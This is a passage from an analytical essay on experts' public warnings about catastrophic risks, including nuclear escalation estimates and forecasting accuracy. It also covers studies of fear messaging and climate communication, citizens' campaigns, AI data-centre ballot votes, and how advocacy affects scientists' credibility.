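The final figure is 1 in 2,000. Doubling the probability at the third step, from 10 to 20 per cent, raises it to 1 in 1,000. Doubling the fourth instead has the same effect on the final figure but leaves the chance of a nuclear explosion in Ukraine at 1 per cent. An analyst who doubles all four probabilities gets 1 in 125, sixteen times the original answer, although none of the four judgements looks outlandish beside the first analyst's.

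Other routes to war weaken the effect. If a false alarm has its own 1 in 2,000 chance of starting the same war, the total is about 1 in 1,000, and doubling the chance of one step on the battlefield route raises the total by only half. The figure also depends on how the expert defines nuclear war. The 2018 paper defines it as beginning at the third step, so an expert could truthfully tell one reporter that the chance is 1 per cent and, by counting from a later step, tell another that it is 1 in 2,000.

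### One in six, or one in five hundred

On 3 October 2022 Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters who publish their track record, estimated a 5.3 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month and a 16 per cent chance within a year. For the one-year period, they estimated a 9.6 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine and, if it did, a 23 per cent chance that London would be hit. Multiplied together, the one-year figures give a 0.36 per cent chance of London being hit.

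Soon afterwards the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of a major nuclear war between the United States and Russia at one in six. He gave a 30 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, an 80 per cent chance that NATO would answer with a conventional strike on Russian forces, and a 70 per cent chance that this would escalate to all-out war.

These headline figures are not for quite the same event, and Tegmark set no end date. But an attack on London is a reasonable stand-in for a major war, and on that basis Tegmark's estimate was more than 40 times higher than the forecasters'. Nearly all of the gap came from what they expected to happen after Putin used the bomb. On whether he would use it, the question that dominated the news, Tegmark's 30 per cent was less than twice the forecasters' 16. But Tegmark gave a 56 per cent chance that one bomb in Ukraine would lead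 to all-out war, while the forecasters' figures imply about a 2 per cent chance that it would lead to an attack on London.

Tegmark believed NATO leaders' warnings of a forceful response, and thought past near misses showed that both powers were better at escalating than at backing down. One of the Samotsvety forecasters expected Russia to begin with the "least" frightening option, perhaps a test or a strike on a small island, because each intermediate step might win concessions. A critic of Tegmark's estimated the same three steps at 10, 25 and 8 per cent, for a combined probability of 1 in 500, partly because Washington had so far taken great care to avoid fighting Russia directly.

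Samotsvety's forecasters also disagreed more than their combined figure suggests. Their seven estimates of the chance of nuclear use within a month ranged from 0.1 to 27 per cent. A day after publishing, the group corrected an error in how it had combined the estimates, and by 19 October it thought them a bit out of date. Its direct estimate for an attack on London in October was 0.066 per cent, more than three times the figure implied by its month-by-month chain. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a false alarm could lead to an attack on London without any prior explosion in Ukraine.

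In October Baum defended the practice of estimating the probability of nuclear war, although he had declined to give a figure himself in March. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, had argued in public that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate how often they happen, so a probability is meaningless. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recounts Baum's reply that this objection applies only to probabilities that come from counting past events. A Bayesian probability measures how strongly somebody believes something, and the person revises it as evidence arrives. Robert de Neufville, Baum's co-author on the 2018 model, had produced a Bayesian estimate that March, putting the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill somebody by 1 July at 4 per cent.

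The Brookings commentary agrees with Podvig on the practical question. It argues that no one can determine which subjective estimate of the risk is right, and that outsiders' estimates tend to keep rising. Moscow makes its threats openly because it gains from seeming willing to carry them out, while much of the effort to prevent escalation happens in private. The commentary therefore recommends that analysts make only relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", and concentrate on reducing whatever Putin might hope to gain from a nuclear strike.

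The point about hidden restraint is good and applies to everyone who comments from outside government. The remedy is less convincing. "More than yesterday" is still a comparison of probabilities, and without numbers nobody would have noticed that Tegmark and the forecasters disagreed mainly about NATO's response and what would follow it. According to a commentary that CNN (2022) published in June, numbers also help people divide money and attention among dangers and see later where they went wrong.

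Officials were using numbers anyway. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that American intelligence saw a 50 per cent chance of Putin ordering a nuclear strike if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops at Kherson. The briefing apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* quotes William Burns, then director of the CIA, confirming in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk". The 50 per cent estimate was compatible with the forecasters' 5 per cent because it applied only if the troops were encircled. If encirclement had been 10 per cent likely, the chance of a nuclear strike by this route alone would have been 5 per cent. The Russians withdrew from the city in November, so nobody learned whether the intelligence estimate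 was right.

An outside expert had no access to that briefing and could not have improved on it. But Baum or anyone else with a model could tell the public which step in the chain of events a given piece of news affected. Someone who has seen the chain knows that a Russian alert would be more worrying than another threatening speech, and that the American response to a first strike would matter about as much as the strike itself.

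### Fame, accuracy and events that never happen

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and checked them against what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Those the media consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock also found that people who explained everything through one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, though television producers would understandably prefer the first kind.

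The correlation between media attention and overconfidence may arise because producers choose overconfident people or because having an audience makes people overconfident. Which explanation is right hardly matters to the listener, but it matters to the expert, because if attention causes overconfidence, a careful researcher who starts giving interviews will get worse at judging risk and should keep a written record of forecasts as a check. However, Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions about elections, economies and wars, and none of them had to estimate the chance of something without a modern precedent.

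A later project came closer to that. From June to October 2022, as nuclear alarm grew, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's mind.

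By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on them, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasts from either group did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a commentator has reason to report the spread of expert opinion along with a personal view.

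The exceptions concerned AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI tests, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The specialists were therefore less wrong on the subject that had most divided the two groups, although four tests of one fast-moving technology are little more than a single piece of evidence.

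This evidence does not show whom to believe about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The simple rules also did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecaster who always predicts no change will have an excellent record even just before a nuclear war.

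A quiet month is even weaker evidence than the ten quiet years after the Lugar survey. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of nuclear use at 5 per cent in each month of high tension, and another puts it at 0.5 per cent. A month without a nuclear explosion favours the second forecaster by 0.995 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. It would take about 65 such months to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1, and there have been far fewer comparable crises than that since the Cold War began. A single explosion would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but if it led to a general war, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. For this reason *Ukraine Post 8*, a blog post on the 2022 estimates, calls wagers and scoring rules "essentially useless" for this question.

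Researchers can still find out what experts disagree about. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment study gave 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists, country experts and others invented crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the participants estimated the chance of escalation from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of that attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis recurred every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about eleven seconds, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants' fields of expertise were unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

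The same estimates were more consistent on a narrower question. They implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before the crisis had killed 100 people. The study therefore suggests more work on preventing early alerts, which governments have some experience managing. It also gives some reason to doubt that a model will produce good advice by itself. At two of the three workshops, the organisers told participants which step the participants' own figures showed was most valuable to prevent, but the participants often struggled to name a practical way to prevent it.

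### The limits of competence

When Covid-19 spread in 2020, GCRI told its readers, "We are not pandemics experts," and looked for other ways a background in catastrophic risk might help. Jared Brown, its adviser on government affairs, wrote about the Defense Production Act, a law that lets an American president direct industry in an emergency. He argued that improvised use of the law showed how badly the government had prepared. The essay required knowledge of the federal government but not of virology. The institute's main research on the pandemic came two years later, when it compared how China and Western Australia had kept the virus out.

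Nuclear war was closer to Baum's own work, but he was still cautious about it. In *Early reflections and resources on the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, which he wrote three weeks into the war, he described himself as a generalist who sometimes works on nuclear weapons, while whole communities of people do little else. Several times he had thought of something that seemed useful to do, then found on closer inspection that it was a bad idea or that better-qualified people had already done it. At other times he kept quiet because specialists were making the same points better than he could.

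He looked for neglected topics that suited him. One was the danger that an exploding asteroid might be mistaken for a nuclear attack, which he had published on and few other people were thinking about. After corresponding with others about it, he concluded that the danger was smaller than he had supposed, which was useful to know but unlikely to make the news.

Baum also warned colleagues that understanding the moral importance of global catastrophe is "a weak basis for making specific policy recommendations". By that standard, the institute's remarks on the no-fly zone were at the limit of its expertise. Judging how Moscow would react to NATO aircraft over Ukraine takes knowledge of Russia and air power, which a model with 14 scenarios cannot replace. The signatories had some standing to insist that decision-makers consider the risk of nuclear war, but much less to recommend a particular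 decision.

Baum's practical advice was more modest. He thought people who could leave a major city with very little trouble or expense might as well do so. Everyone else should make ordinary emergency preparations and follow specialists such as Podvig and Hans Kristensen, who monitor nuclear forces and would be among the first to report a change. He gave little weight to probability estimates in these decisions because they go out of date so fast. In mid-February, de Neufville had cut his estimate that Russia would attack Ukraine from 65 to 25 per cent within about three days, as tensions seemed to ease. Russia attacked less than two weeks later. Baum did not think this made de Neufville a bad forecaster, but anyone who had read only the second figure would have been poorly prepared.

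The institute has continued to comment on wars. In February 2026 Baum wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine might seem low but that there were warning signs of change. In March he called the war on Iran, then under way, a lesson in "tragically bad high-stakes decision-making" and considered what it meant for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. Historians and specialists on Iran are better placed to judge the decisions, but few of them would ask what the war meant for AI and the climate, so a generalist has less competition on those questions. That same month, the institute turned to outside experts for a collection of articles on world peace.

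## Do public warnings change opinion or policy?

GCRI called its 2022 interviews a success without measuring what listeners had learned from them. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of warnings, mostly about AI, by showing people a news item or a talk and comparing their views before and after, or with the views of people who saw nothing. These tests generally show that a warning leaves people somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that worried people then act, or that governments change policy in response.

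### What a warning does to beliefs

*AI x-risk in the news* describes one of the earlier tests, run in April 2023 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. The Observatory split 350 Americans into seven groups of 50, gave each group one real news item about AI and extinction to read or watch, and asked the same questions before and after. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52 per cent of a group moved AI up their list of likely causes of human extinction or added it. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a first round in December 2022, with 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

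Neither round had a control group. People who are asked the same question before and after watching a video about AI killing everyone can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Existential Risk Observatory also suggested that trusted outlets persuade more, because the two Fox News items raised awareness least and fewer participants trusted Fox. But the items differed in both content and source. With 50 people in a group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 48 and 30 per cent about 6 per cent of the time.

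Participants in both rounds were asked for the three most likely causes of extinction before they were shown anything. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent named AI, and in April 2023, 12.3 per cent did, a rise of 78 per cent (the Observatory mistakenly reported 178). Between the two rounds, ChatGPT had become famous and a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in AI development, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to warnings and how much to ChatGPT itself. The first round also included Dutch people, and the second did not.

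Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a stronger design. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

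The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 7 per cent of the scale's length. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out concern about AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the complaint is right, people who read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation. Mostly they did not, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. The second experiment did support the editors, as readers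 of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought the present harms were more likely than the catastrophes.

So one person can worry about both extinction and harms such as deepfakes. But the complaint is also that warnings about extinction take up newspaper space, legislators' time and research money, which are limited. An experiment on individual readers cannot show whether a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction would otherwise have spent it on deepfakes.

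On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Around 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but that is a move of only one answer option, because the options in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

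The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk with that title and arrived with a median estimate ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. The most useful result is that newcomers and experts responded differently. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but newcomers, who make up most of the public, do seem easier to persuade.

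In January 2023, Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, and he described the survey in *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023). Participants read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether the West should retaliate with nuclear weapons. Half of them had first seen graphics explaining nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was lower among those who had seen the graphics, by 16 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in Britain.

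Those figures are relative. Fewer than one person in five supported retaliation to begin with, so the graphics lowered support by roughly three percentage points. With about 750 people in each group, a difference of that size in one country could easily be due to chance, though the result is more persuasive because support fell in both countries. The survey is still valuable because Ingram asked what people wanted a government to do, and information about soot apparently changed some of their answers. Few participants had heard of nuclear winter from recent media or research, so the information was new to most of them.

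None of these researchers reported asking the same people again weeks later. An expert who gives an interview can reasonably expect to raise some listeners' estimates of the danger by a few points that day, but nobody has shown how much of the increase lasts until the next election.

### Why fear needs something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages mainly in public health, where the speaker wants people to stop smoking or get vaccinated. One standard account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a listener first judges whether the threat is serious and could affect her. If not, she ignores the message. If so, she becomes afraid and judges whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she tries to reduce the danger. Otherwise she tries to reduce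 her fear, perhaps by changing the subject or deciding that the expert is exaggerating.

In a classic 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students a more or a less frightening pamphlet about tetanus and urged them to get a free injection on campus. The more frightening pamphlet left students more worried, but it did not get more of them vaccinated. About 28 per cent of students got the injection if they had also received a map and a request to plan the visit, against 3 per cent of those who had not. This practical help did not work unless students also received one of the frightening pamphlets.

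Later research suggests that frightening messages work better than their reputation implies. Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages reliably backfired.

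This research does not transfer easily to global catastrophes. A student can protect herself against tetanus in ten minutes, but she can do little about nuclear winter except press her government to act. To act on a warning, she has to believe both that the government might listen and that the policy would work. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on existential risk, likewise argues that a campaign that aims simply to "inform people about AI risk" has no particular audience and gives people nothing to do. The guide also warns that a campaign can do harm if it blames people for failing to act when they had no way to act.

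In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a master's project at Oxford that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. One article covered only the dangers of AI, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from the dangers to the efforts. The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

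All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Johanna found that people supported regulation more if they thought it would work, as Witte's model would predict. However, this part of the analysis is only correlational, and people who already favour regulation may also tend to think it works. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that support for legal regulation depended largely on how adequate people thought existing policy was, and much less directly on ideology. Experts who want a law might therefore do well to explain where the present rules fall short, but no experiment has yet compared this with a simple warning.

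The articles had only small effects on whether people planned to read more about AI risk or talk to someone about it, and people may not have acted on those plans.

### Sharing is easier than planting trees

Climate researchers have done more to measure what people do. The largest experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and emissions on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree to be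 planted.

| Outcome | Most effective message or exercise | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the threat feel closer | 2.3% higher |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% higher |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% higher |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

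The message meant to provoke negative emotions had by far the largest effect in the experiment, but on the outcome that required the least from participants. It did not increase tree planting and appeared to reduce it, as did three other messages, including the letter that had increased policy support the most.

The four messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent more time on the survey probably had less patience left for checking numbers, so we can't conclude that fear makes people lazy. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the other messages seemed to increase tree planting, though the negative one was not among them. They had not planned that analysis in advance, and they doubted whether it would apply to actions that take no time, such as donating. It is safer to conclude that sharing can rise a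 lot without any rise in effort, so an expert whose alarming thread goes viral has little reason to think her readers will do more than share it.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) later tested political action more directly, comparing 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. Participants could sign up for newsletters, write to their representatives or donate money, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The most consistently effective message was that people could achieve something together and that taking part would feel good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This fits the fear research, because the message addressed the listener's second question, whether anything she does will work.

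Few studies measure behaviour. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that present environmental problems as health problems, covered 24 studies described as research on behaviour, but only ten measured what people did. The others measured what people said they intended to do.

Repeated contact may achieve more than a single message. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action recorded civic and political actions at a rate 34 per cent higher than the control group. These actions included looking up information, talking to friends and joining a campaign. The absolute difference was small, with the average participant recording at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, against 16 in the control group. In *A climate action intervention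 increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave students in the Netherlands a six-week course of interactive lessons. They found increases in advocacy, activism and civic participation, but the study had only 31 students on the course and 27 in the control group.

Climate change differs from other catastrophic risks in two ways that affect these results. Participants in the 63-country experiment already rated their belief at about 86 out of 100 on average, so there was little room to increase it. Most people know much less about nuclear winter or loss of control over AI, so warnings about those dangers could well change their beliefs more. On the other hand, people who worry about the climate have familiar things to do, from joining a group to voting for a carbon tax, while somebody who has just learned about nuclear winter may not know whom to write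 to or what to ask for.

### Did citizens' campaigns change policy?

Few researchers can run experiments on governments, so the evidence on policy comes mostly from history. In June 2026 Baum published a review comparing campaigns that involved large numbers of citizens with those that did not. He credits citizens with successes including nuclear arms control in the 1980s and American climate policy. In both cases a popular campaign came before the policy, but other things had also changed.

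The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980, when the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, freeze measures gave frightened people an easy way to act, by voting yes, and passed in nine of the ten states that voted on one.

The nuclear freeze movement did not get a freeze. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983, and a year later President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. The 1987 treaty that abolished the superpowers' medium-range land-based missiles came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union, and it probably would not have happened without him. Baum believes that citizens helped to end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. The second claim is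 almost impossible to test, because nobody knows how likely that war was.

There is better support for a more limited claim, made by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest helped push American governments, including Reagan's, into arms talks. If he is right, the campaign got negotiators to the table earlier, though it did not decide what they signed. Another political scientist, Matthew Evangelista, gave more of the credit to experts. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) he traced how American and Soviet scientists who knew one another carried ideas about arms control to Soviet leaders. This was close to an insider strategy, and it worked partly because Gorbachev was willing to listen. Public pressure in the United States and private advice in the Soviet Union may both have been necessary.

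US climate policy offers an apparent comparison between lobbying insiders and building public support. In January 2009 the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, published a detailed plan to cap emissions and let firms trade permits, then lobbied Congress for it. The House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212, as Theda Skocpol recounts in *Naming the Problem*, but the Senate never voted on it. Skocpol thought the coalition had bargained with insiders and neglected to build popular support outside Washington. According to Baum, climate advocates failed while they pursued a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they engaged the grassroots. The obvious example of that success is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law the United States has passed.

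Grassroots groups had grown by then. In 2018 young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, and climate soon became a leading issue for Democratic candidates. But the two bills also differed in other ways. The 2009 bill would have raised the price of fossil fuels and needed 60 votes in the Senate. The 2022 law mostly offered tax credits, and Democrats passed it under a budget procedure that required only a simple majority, with the vice-president breaking a tie. The final text came out of private talks between Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Joe Manchin, a senator from a coal state. Activists probably helped to keep climate on the agenda long enough for those talks to happen. But if Democrats had lost one Senate race in Georgia, the law would very likely have failed despite the same activism.

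The Union of Concerned Scientists told its supporters that its scientists and advocates had been "essential in shaping and advancing" many of the policies in the Act. They may have been, but a fundraising organisation has an interest in claiming credit for any success. The law also proved less durable than its supporters had hoped, as a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits in July 2025.

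Neither history shows that an expert's public warning causes a law. Together they suggest that popular pressure matters when a decision is already within reach, either by persuading leaders to open negotiations or by keeping a party committed to a subject until it has the votes. Historians can always find a campaign that came before a reform, so a fair test would also have to count the campaigns that were not followed by one, which are easier to forget.

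Insiders may also do better on subjects the public ignores. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when voters don't consider an issue important. An adviser on asteroid defence might therefore achieve more in private than by campaigning publicly. But Trippenbach and colleagues think the public has to become involved in AI, because the insiders there include technology companies with a lot of money to spend on lobbying. They also think that talk of extinction is a bad way to involve the public.

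### Talk of extinction and the data centre votes

One argument against talk of extinction is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Another is that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite enormous coverage of the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

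In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, though they came fourth out of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. It also measures which message people find compelling, not whether they go on to sign a petition or call a politician. In the same project's discussion groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore not be the one that leads people to take political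 action.

The freeze campaign is also a problem for the argument, because it mobilised millions of people against the end of civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in the early 1980s many people still remembered bombed cities, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but the campaign also had an obvious demand. Warnings about AI have often lacked one, which may explain the poor response better than the psychology of death does.

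Opinion polls show broad agreement about the risks of AI but little urgency. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to figures that Kestin and Soares collected. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, the figure was about 40 per cent. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in several polls up to 2025 said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Agreeing with a statement in a poll is easy, and politicians who see 70 per cent agreement still don't know how many of those people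 would change their vote.

Events in 2026 have supported part of the argument. Warnings about losing control of AI became far more prominent after the paper appeared, but the most effective ones came from company employees and chief executives, who were reacting largely to what AI systems had started to do. Talk of extinction has evidently mobilised some influential insiders, but it has not yet drawn crowds on the scale of 1982.

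The clearest popular revolt against the AI industry has been over data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

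Four months before the vote, Baum cited opposition to data centres as a sign that citizen advocacy works, because it was shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business. The results support him on that point and fit the advice to talk about things that affect people's daily lives, since people see their electricity bills and can vote against a data centre they blame for them.

But these voters were not responding mainly to warnings about catastrophe, and their victories do not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in another. It can also satisfy many opponents by generating its own power, recycling its cooling water and paying more local tax, and then train the same model. An expert who joined such a campaign to slow AI down would be working with residents who could reasonably leave it once their bills stopped rising.

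## Does speaking out cost experts credibility or standing?

An expert who campaigned against data centres would gain some support among local residents. But supporters of the industry might stop believing her research, officials who had thought her neutral might stop asking for her advice, and colleagues might decide that she had given up science for politics. She could easily lose the trust of one of these groups and keep that of the others. Researchers have studied the public most, usually by presenting Americans with a fictional climate scientist. They have also surveyed scientists about their peers, but there is little evidence about officials beyond individual cases.

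### Backing a policy

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, and 83 per cent agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23 per cent opposed scientists actively advocating for specific policies, although many others took no side. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low.

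People who approve of advocacy in general may still resent a scientist who advocates something they dislike. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested this by showing 1,235 Americans the biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of several Facebook posts by him, ranging from a plain report of new evidence to a call for a particular policy. Participants found him about as credible when he called for action, or specifically for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he only described the evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

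One of the researchers was more cautious in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so keeping quiet would not have won them over. He was also an older white man, and the public may give such a scientist more freedom to advocate than it gives a woman or someone who isn't white.

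*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) had Wilson write about other subjects. Each of 2,453 Americans read an opinion piece in which he only described a danger, or also made either a mild or a contentious proposal. When he called for a law requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot, his credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. When he wrote about severe weather, either kind of proposal raised it by more than a quarter of a point. On climate change, the mild proposal raised his credibility and the contentious one made no difference. Readers seem to have cared more about what he recommended than about whether a scientist should recommend anything.

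Advocacy also raised a scientist's credibility in an experiment by van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*. Readers thought the advocate cared more about society. The text they read was about the benefits of greenery in gardens, which few people oppose.

Protesting damages experts' credibility more than making recommendations does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare a climate researcher who gave public lectures with one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants judged the activist slightly less competent and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both messages about equally. In a second experiment, 636 Americans compared a researcher who had been arrested for blocking trains with one who only taught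 and did research. They rated the credibility of the arrested researcher's findings at 6.7 out of 10, still a fairly good score, and the other's at 8.2. They also trusted the arrested researcher's whole field a little less. Each participant rated both researchers, which may have exaggerated the difference.

None of these experiments concerned nuclear war, asteroids or AI. An expert who calls for better asteroid telescopes is probably in a similar position to Wilson on severe weather, while one who calls for compulsory vaccination in the next pandemic should expect to lose some listeners. The effect of speaking out about AI is harder to predict, because American opinion about it does not yet divide neatly by party.

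### Backing a party

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. Among Biden supporters, it raised that trust by 0.11 standard deviations.

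Participants could then ask for articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the design chose *Nature* as a source, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. The second group also trusted American scientists in general slightly less. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

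Zhang measured these effects only once, a few minutes after people read the message, and many Trump supporters outside the experiment may never have heard of the endorsement. Knowing of the endorsement also made little difference to whether Trump supporters believed a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change that Zhang attributed to *Nature*.

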